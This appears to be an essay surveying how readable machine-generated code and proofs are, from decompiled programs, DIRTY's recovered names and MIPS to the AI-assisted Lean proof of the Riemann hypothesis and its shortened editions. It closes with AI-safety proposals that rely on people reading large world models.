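To test behaviour, the researchers gave an LLM up to 50 rounds to repair the decompiled code until it compiled, then ran it alongside the original. With the best combination of decompiler and LLM, only 22.3% of programs matched the original's behaviour fully or in part, and 1.2% printed exactly the same output. Each program contains between 12 and 48 of the small functions, so one bad function is probably enough to prevent an exact match, but these results are still poor for code that people might want to patch and run again.

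Readability was a rough guide to which tool was better, since the tools that produced the most readable code also tended to reproduce behaviour most faithfully. It was a bad guide across compiler settings, because the most aggressively optimized programs gave the least readable code but the most faithful behaviour.

*Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) describes D-LiFT, an LLM trained with a score that checks correctness first and rates readability only for code that passes. The paper criticizes the readability rating for relying on superficial signs, such as variable names and `goto` statements.

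*R2I* (Eom, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a more elaborate formula, combining 31 features of decompiled code into one index that agreed well with people's judgements in a survey. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a third common measure, similarity to the original source, does not necessarily mean the code is correct or readable.

Readability also depends on the reader's experience. In a 12-person study reported in *ALT4Decompile* (2025), beginners benefited most from a system that recovers loops, while professionals rated it lower. The paper attributes this to experts already being able to read raw decompiler output. *Decompiling the Synergy* observed 24 novices and 24 experts working with LLMs for over 109 hours and found both benefits and harms. It recommends using LLMs as a quick first filter and having an expert interpret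 the results.

### Recovered names in a controlled study

*Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis et al., 2021) introduces DIRTY, a tool that predicts the variable names and types that a compiler has discarded. DIRTY recovers the programmer's original name 66.4% of the time and the original type 75.8% of the time, which should help readers.

In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested DIRTY on 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, most of them students. Each participant saw four short functions and answered two questions about each. For each function, participants were randomly assigned to see either plain Hex-Rays output, with names like `a1` and `v5`, or the same code with DIRTY's suggestions.

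The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy or speed, but the study doesn't rule out an effect: the 95% interval runs from about 40% lower odds of a correct answer to about 45% higher odds. Results also differed between functions. DIRTY's names seemed to help with a function that joins two file paths. In another function, people took three and a half minutes longer to reach the right answer with them, perhaps because DIRTY had given the name `ret` to a variable that the function never returns.

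The clearest result involved a function that visits every node of a tree and takes three inputs: the tree, a function to call at each node, and some extra information. DIRTY found plausible names but attached them to the wrong inputs. It called the extra information `cmp`, as if it were a comparison function, and called the real function `e`. Nearly half of the people who saw DIRTY's version matched the inputs to their purposes incorrectly, while almost everyone who saw the plain code got them right (p = 0.011).

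The line `ret = (e)(cmp, t)` showed the answer, since it calls `e`. Participants who looked at how the code used each input tended to answer correctly, unlike those who relied on the names. Across all the functions, people who answered incorrectly also trusted DIRTY's types more. The experiments on LLMs with borrowed names found the same weakness, but in this study the readers were people and a real tool had made the mistake.

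Participants still strongly preferred code with DIRTY's names, so preference is a poor indicator of understanding. Similarity to the original names was no better an indicator. By one measure of similarity, closer matches were associated with slower and less accurate answers. However, the study used only four functions, which gives only four similarity scores, so the pattern may mostly reflect which function was hardest.

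### Python from a small neural network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, start from something even less readable than machine code. Their method, MIPS, trains a small neural network on examples and then translates the network into Python. The network is recurrent, which means that it reads a list one item at a time and updates an internal state:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

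yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ is the state and yᵢ is the output. MIPS looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then checks whether the states form a regular pattern. Suppose the state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and the network evidently stores whole numbers. Finally, MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce f and g.

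For adding two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. The resulting program contains these lines:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

`c` and `d` are the current digits, and `b` is the digit carried over. The symbol `^` gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This is the method children learn at school, but a reader has to work out that `b` is the carry. The researchers also used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length.

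A program extracted from a neural network may be understandable only if the network's weights are simplified first. For the task of summing the last five numbers, the unsimplified network gave a program with lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480` and the output `-d+483`. After simplification, five variables hold the last five numbers and the output is `a+b+c+d+e`. The two programs give identical results, which can be checked by tracing a single input of 1 through the first program. It adds 1 to the output for five steps and then has no further effect.

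MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, writing code from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks could learn perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures happened in translating the networks into code.

In some cases the state was slightly noisy and a few entries in the extracted table were wrong, so the formula search failed, although a person could still have guessed the rule. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent digit, the network stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS can't turn into bits or whole numbers.

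The method also tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns. Two bits allow 24 matchings, three allow 40,320, and four allow about 20 trillion. This may be why MIPS solved the task of checking whether the last three bits contain an odd number of 1s, but failed on the same task with four bits. The networks were tiny by current standards, and Michaud and colleagues call the work a "modest first attempt".

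### Shorter proofs and clearer ones

Formal proofs are easier to rewrite safely. A new proof only has to establish the same theorem, which the proof checker can confirm, even if it works differently from the old one.

*REFACTOR* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to find parts of a proof that deserve to be separate theorems. On unseen proofs, the network extracted 19.6% of the theorems that people had used. It also found 16 new theorems in the library of Metamath, a proof system. After refactoring, the library's proofs were shorter and used each new theorem 733.5 times on average. This is far more reuse than in LEGO-Prover, but it doesn't show whether mathematicians would recognize the theorems as ideas.

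LLMs can now shorten proofs, and *ProofOptimizer* (2025) reports reductions of 87%, 57% and 49% on three sets of Lean proofs. The other benefits it lists, faster-running proofs and better training data, are mainly for machines. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) observes that earlier work on proof size mostly aimed at shorter proofs, faster checking or better provers.

*NanoProof* (2026) shortens proofs for human readers. It removes one step at a time and keeps the change if the proof still works. After each success it starts over, because a step may become removable only after another has been removed, as may have happened with `clip` and `arcsin`. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) instead aims to improve structure, using agents to split a long generated proof into separate theorems and Lean to check each change.

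Deleting a step that does nothing almost certainly helps a reader, but other ways of shortening a proof can help or hurt. In Lean, `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]` proves that 2ab is never more than a² + b². The line is short and contains the whole idea, that (a − b)² can't be negative. The command `norm_num` can prove that 9,973 is prime, which is shorter still, but the reader learns only that a computer checked it.

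*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) treats conciseness, simplicity of ideas and lightness of calculation as separate qualities. Its instructions for writing a simpler proof call for the standard method and advise against clever tricks, even though such tricks often make a proof shorter. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), fourteen people familiar with Lean and geometry instead judged how faithfully formal proofs followed Euclid's steps. Even a short proof would rate badly if it skipped half of them.

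### What a rewrite can lose

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can always tell whether two ordinary programs are equivalent, so someone has to find a separate proof for each pair.

Most people rely on tests instead. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) ran original and refactored programs on thousands of automatically generated inputs. Six LLMs, including GPT-4o, changed the program's behaviour in 19% to 35% of refactorings. The existing tests missed about 21% of these changes, so roughly 4% to 7% of all refactorings were wrong but still passed. The true figures for these models could be higher, because generated inputs can also miss differences, though newer models may do better.

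Tests can also fail when the program still behaves as before, because some depend on the internal structure that refactoring changes (*SemaDiff*, 2026).

Rare cases are the hardest to preserve when simplifying a program. Suppose a program treats a single 32-bit number differently from all the others. Ten thousand random tests have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of including that number, so a simplifier that deletes whatever makes little difference in tests would almost certainly delete the special case. One of the steps that produced Lion worked this way, but it was fairly safe because the search language had no conditional statements and so no rare branches. In malware, the special number may be the command that starts the attack, and the simplified program would then be missing the code the analyst was looking for.

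## Very large programs and subjects nobody yet understands

People could cut Lion from 21 statements to six because the whole program fitted on a page and they already knew what an optimizer does. A learned model of the whole world would have neither advantage. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether it would still help for such a model to be code.

### Random strings in place of labels

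In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth disputes the common view that symbolic models are readable and neural networks aren't. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects how often it rains and how often a sprinkler runs, rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

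The diagram looks perfectly clear. But the same arrows and the same calculations could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Wentworth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Interpreting a model means working out what its parts correspond to in the world.
2. The labels don't settle this, because the calculations ignore them. The model works just as well if random strings replace "rain" and "sprinkler".
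3. Without labels, a reader has to discover what each node stands for, which is the same problem as discovering what a neuron in a neural network stands for.
4. Symbolic models are therefore no easier to interpret than neural networks.

He adds that neural networks at least look as opaque as they are, whereas calling a node "sprinkler" can make people think they understand it. The study of decompiled code gives this some support, since misplaced names misled nearly half the people who saw them.

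The first premise sets a demanding standard for explaining what a program is for, but it doesn't cover following the program's steps. A person can trace a short list-processing program by hand whatever its functions are called, which isn't possible with a large neural network. Someone who cares about following steps could therefore accept everything Wentworth says about labels and still prefer code.

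The second premise is true of the calculations, but one commenter thought it led to an unfair comparison. Models that people call interpretable usually have parts that a person chose, and a neural network would be readable too if someone chose the meaning of every neuron and set the weights to match. On this view, neural networks are hard to read because they are learned, so a fair comparison would be between a learned network and a learned program.

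Other commenters attacked the third premise. They argued that researchers would count it as a major advance to discover that a neural network was running a standard algorithm for probabilistic reasoning on some huge, unlabelled diagram, even if they still didn't understand the diagram. Anyone who uses such a diagram directly, they said, has that knowledge from the start. Someone defending the post replied that this was a decent argument and partly accepted it.

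### Game engines and a model of everything

Xuan replied to Wentworth that the structure that designers build in usually stays readable, and that names can be recovered afterwards. Since then, the evidence on naming methods has been mixed, as LILO's `replace_first_occurrence` shows.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepted that programs are more readable than neural networks but doubted that this would matter. He imagined future researchers using program synthesis to build a model of everything, including the colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day, and when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the handwriting programs of Lake and colleagues. He saw no reason to expect its structure to stay readable, and wondered how anyone would label a great physicist's intuitions in English.

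Byrnes also thought that Wentworth's title went too far. If a program needs five unlabelled numbers where a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, people can't read either. The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, so one can't tell much from it about whether anyone can understand the program.

The writer gwern proposed a more extreme rule, that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. Byrnes called this an exaggeration, since even the handwriting model is useful, and suggested "too simple to be sufficient for AGI" instead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

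Xuan replied with three counterexamples: the Unity game engine; Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. These are large symbolic models of parts of the world. Perhaps no single person fully understands any of them, but people can use, repair and extend them.

The examples disprove gwern's rule but don't fully resolve Byrnes's concern. People built these systems piece by piece, and each piece had an author who knew what it was for and could explain it to colleagues. Most people who use a game engine read its documentation and never look at its code. A learned program of the same size would have no such authors. Xuan concedes much of this, describing program synthesis as still at an early stage in reproducing the human ability to build such models.

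### Five million lines with nonsense names

In a later discussion, Byrnes compared a neural network that classifies images using 100 million weights with a Python program that does the same job in 5 million lines and has a million nonsense variable names. He wrote that the program is less inscrutable, but not by a huge amount.

At ten seconds a line, one person would need about seven working years to read the program once. Spending a minute on each name to find a better one would take another eight. A team of 50 could do both in a few months, provided that each part of the program makes sense by itself. No team, however large, could understand the network by reading its weights one at a time.

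The two sides disagree about whether a program's parts can be understood separately. PoE-World's 4,000 lines of rules already can't be fully understood this way, because a reader needs the weights of other rules to know what any one rule does. If a program of 5 million lines is like that throughout, adding readers won't help much, and Byrnes is right that the advantage is small.

The person he was arguing with replied that code has advantages beyond being read. Code consists of discrete statements, so it is easier to prove things about it, and software could rewrite it into clearer forms without changing what it computes. This commenter also mentioned neural networks that learned modular arithmetic, the kind used for clock times, by means of Fourier transforms. In Python, the obvious program for this is much clearer than a translation of the network's method:

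`(a + b) % 12`

Byrnes answered that the example is atypical, because modular arithmetic needs no unlabelled numbers, while recognizing objects needs a great many. People can distinguish tens of thousands of kinds of object, so he didn't believe a few hundred lines would be enough. He expected a rewritten version to be less inscrutable than the original, but still inscrutable. He also argued that a proof can't cover what an AI will do in the real world, because the real world isn't written down in the proof system.

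He was guessing about programs that nobody had yet written. In November 2026 something fairly similar appeared, at more than three times the size.

### Concepts that readers already had

The optimistic evidence includes DreamCoder's best-known inventions, which are `map`, `filter`, `fold`, the dot product and an inverse-square law. LILO's clearest function is a list of vowels, and DreamProver's clearest lemmas are named after mathematicians.

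All of these are rediscoveries. Readers already have the concept and a word for it, so they mostly need to recognize it. Testing the systems this way was sensible, because researchers can tell whether a rediscovery is correct, but it biases the sample. The results cover only functions that a person would also have invented, and the interesting question is how readable a learned function is when nobody has invented it before.

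How researchers present their libraries probably adds to the bias, because functions they recognize are easier to print and caption. The drawing functions labelled "s-curve" and "arc", which Ellis and colleagues thought might be less interpretable, may be more typical of what a system finds when no existing concept matches. The experiments with human readers have the same gap, since the readers already knew what a grandparent is.

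FunSearch's rotating digits are the best counterexample in earlier sections, because experts learned of the symmetry by reading the code. But the function was short, and it ranked objects that mathematicians had already defined.

### Endgames that chess masters could not explain

Donald Michie, who proposed judging learning systems by what they teach people, had seen correct chess programs that expert readers could not understand. When few pieces are left on the board, a computer can work backward from every checkmate and store the best move for every position. The resulting table is free of errors but includes no explanation of why each move is best.

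In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side of the queen against rook ending, which textbooks treated as a routine win. A computer defended, using a table computed by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs. Browne started from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, but he failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allow. After studying the ending, he tried again and succeeded on the 50th move. The computer had defended in ways that looked wrong to a strong player, such as moving the rook away from its king.

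A later table by Thompson was even harder to learn from. Since 1851, experts had regarded a certain defensive position in the ending of two bishops against a knight as a draw. In 1983 the table showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take them 66 moves. Michie's colleagues arranged for John Roycroft, an endgame specialist, to study the table for a method that people could use. He did not master the ending, even with the table's infallible answers.

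Michie's circle also tried learned rules, which should be easier to read than a table. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 produced decision trees for judging chess positions with a rook against a knight. The trees were accurate and fast, but chess experts could make little sense of them. Alen Shapiro, one of Michie's students, got much clearer rules by having an expert divide the problem into smaller named questions and then learning a small tree for each. A person supplied the structure and the names, as in the handwriting model.

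### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, have real part ½. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average density. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

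The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. No paper accompanied it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct, and looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

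Checking what the proof establishes takes very little reading. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, one file states the theorems and another proves them by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files. Finding out why the theorems are true is harder. Jay (2026) says in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that only one of the files contained any comments.

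This comes close to Wentworth's thought experiment. The files still contain meaningful identifiers, especially those taken from Lean's mathematical library, but nothing that explains what a group of files is for. To help readers, the map's makers had a language model label each of 746 directories from a digest of its identifiers. They also trained a classifier to predict which area of mathematics each file belongs to. Its predictions match a language model's classification about half the time. The map comes with a warning to treat the labels as a guide.

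Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results released at about the same time by how well people had "digested" them. The result about the Euler equations for fluid flow came first because it had a readable written proof. The result about the Navier–Stokes equations came second; its strategy was broadly clear, but the paper still needed proper writing. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last.

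### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers immediately began trying to shrink the proof. Jay reports that one group found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, and much of it is established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. Deleting everything that the final theorems don't use would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

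On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a version that is 99.56% shorter. His method resembles one described earlier for flattening a library. He expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then packed the result into definitions again. This exposed repetition that the boundaries between files had hidden. Some parts needed new arguments, which let him remove, for instance, everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a separate problem in number theory.

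Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short version passed all its checks and proves the same five theorems as the original. There are two editions. The last column of this table extends a rough conversion that Jay made from the original's lines and pages.

| Version | Files | Lines of code | Estimated pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | 17.4 million | over 250,000 |
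| Readable edition | 801 | 300,000 | about 5,000 |
| Compact edition | 792 | 76,000 | under 1,300 |

Byrnes's doubt about rewriting looks too pessimistic here, since software and people together made the proof about 230 times shorter, and a team can now read it. But this success may not carry over to a learned world model. Sernau could replace whole arguments as long as the theorems stayed the same, whereas a rewritten image classifier has to keep giving the right answers for millions of pictures, and no short statement specifies those answers.

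The edition meant for readers has four times as much code as the one meant to be short, and more documentation. Claude wrote both, so it evidently did not treat the shortest description as the clearest. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the longer edition easier. Jay adds that no mathematician had read all of the new proof when it came out.

### What mathematicians have learned so far

About two weeks after the release of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians know its outline much better than they know why its hardest part works. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, presents the argument in three steps.

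The first is a bound on certain sums over prime numbers, after subtracting their expected size. For any small positive number ε, some combination of these sums stays below

x^(½ + 9ε)

for every x in a range from Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such ranges as far out as one likes.

The second step uses the fact that a zero with real part β makes such sums swing by roughly x^β. Suppose there were a zero with β = 0.6. Taking ε = 0.01 gives a bound of x^0.59, which the swings would eventually exceed. So no zero has β = 0.6, and the same reasoning excludes every β above ½.

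The third step uses a reflection, since if ρ is a non-trivial zero of the zeta function, so is 1 − ρ. If a non-trivial zero had real part less than ½, its reflection would have real part greater than ½, but there are no zeros there. All the non-trivial zeros must therefore have real part exactly ½.

The last two steps use familiar methods, so a number theorist can follow them without much trouble. According to the guide, the difficult step is the first, which relies on Galois representations and on chains of about √x theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind.

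Alpöge's announcement gives some idea of where the chains come from. He describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for polynomials over finite number systems. Stepanov's idea was to bound a number of points N by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them m times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

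N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

A large m gives a strong bound. To check that a zero is repeated, you differentiate the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In the new proof, each theta lift in the chain imitates one repetition. Claude proposed making the chain as long as √x, and Alpöge expected this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

People have first understood the parts that resemble something they already knew, as with DreamCoder's library. The new proof is easier to approach than a chess table because each step follows from earlier ones and most of the vocabulary is familiar. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio judged that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So even this proof isn't a clean test of how people cope with concepts they have no words for.

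Mathematicians are also getting much of their understanding through AI. Rubinstein put together a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical language. The guide doesn't prove any of the 13 outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

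Guides like this could contain the same kind of mistake as LILO's descriptions. Rubinstein's list of hypotheses is a good safeguard because readers can see from it exactly where the explanation stops.

Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He argued that a proof once had to come with its author's understanding but no longer does. He concluded that now "the work on RH can begin", and compared Alpöge to someone who has found a book in an immense library, which everyone else can try to read.

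That work needs people to do it. In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", as universities have long done for proofs. In October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) used *oai-math-revised* to invite students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's mathematical papers, which they said can be difficult to understand. Sanderson and Nellore's group both assume that a correct result is worth little to mathematicians until someone has explained it.

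### Reading a world model before trusting an AI

Two proposals for making AI safe depend on people being able to read a very large model of the world. The first is a research plan that Thane Ruthenis published in 2025. Ruthenis doubts that researchers will learn to align a general AI in time, and suggests instead building a powerful model of the world that has no goals of its own and is written in symbols people can read. People could then look up the knowledge they need, such as how to solve alignment. Reading the model should be about as hard as learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook.

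The plan rests on two claims. The first is that the world divides into parts that are simple to understand once you know the level above, as biology divides into organs, tissues and cells. People can hold so little in mind at once that they could hardly make sense of the world otherwise. The second is that this division is also the shortest way to describe the world, so a good enough compression algorithm would find it.

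Library learning has tested only the second claim, and only on a small scale. Compression found `map` and `filter`, but also "three plus a product". The compact and readable editions of the Riemann proof also suggest that compression doesn't always make things readable. Ruthenis could reply that these collections of data were small or unusual, and that compressing a whole world would make coincidences less likely, but nobody can check this at present.

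Ruthenis would start from a symbolic language that people understand. The system could define a better language when this saved space, but it would have to write the definitions in the original one. The definition of anything as opaque as a neural network ought then to be too long to be worth adding. A commenter objected that some Python programs are very hard to understand, and that terse ones can be the worst. Ruthenis agreed that the hope rests partly on the universe being understandable.

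Another objection uses Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that a program must be more complex to predict more complex sequences. Ruthenis answered that a complex model can still be readable. Wikipedia is far too large to remember, but its organization lets people find the page they want. This is a fair reply, though people wrote and organized Wikipedia for other people.

Critics also doubt that readable models could keep up with unreadable ones. One guessed, with great uncertainty, that a readable world model extracted from a hypothetical GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. Another argued that computing power grows much faster than the number of people available to work on interpretation, so developers will keep scaling up systems that nobody can read.

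The plan Ruthenis published was a list of open problems, not a working system. Ruthenis estimated that the work would take three to five years, and certainly less than ten. Wentworth works with David Lorell on one of the main problems, finding the natural divisions of the world mathematically. This fits Wentworth's argument about labels, because a theory of natural divisions would help to identify what an unlabelled node stands for. Outsiders may find it hard to follow progress, since Ruthenis intends to keep the most powerful compression methods private in case others use them to build dangerous AI.

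The second proposal comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. Its many co-authors include Xuan and Tenenbaum. An AI of the kind they describe has three extra components: a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. Before the AI acts, the verifier must prove something like

P(the specification holds | world model, AI's plan) ≥ 1 − δ

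where δ is a risk small enough to accept.

The proof is guaranteed to hold in the real environment only if the world model is accurate. WorldCoder's locked-door program treats lava as a wall, so a verifier could prove from it that no plan ever puts the agent in lava. The proof would be valid for the program, but an agent that relied on it could walk into lava on its first move.

Someone who read the world model could catch this mistake. A more cautious model could also make it harmless by treating any outcome as possible on a lava square, so that the verifier would reject every plan that went there. Dalrymple and his co-authors allow for world models that cover uncertainty in this way, and for models of limited areas, so they don't need a perfect model of everything. But if a model were vague about too much, the verifier would reject nearly every useful plan.

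Byrnes had this proposal in mind when he wrote that the real world won't be encoded in a proof system. His objection is strongest for open-ended tasks that involve people, and weaker for systems such as power grids or chips, where engineers already have good models. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA began funding work in this direction through a programme that Dalrymple designed.

The Riemann proof has since made one part of the proposal look much more practical, because an AI that can produce 17 million lines of correct Lean can probably write most of the proofs a verifier would need. But mathematicians had already agreed on a short, exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis. For a safety proof, the statement would include the world model itself, and people would have to read that model to know what had been proved.
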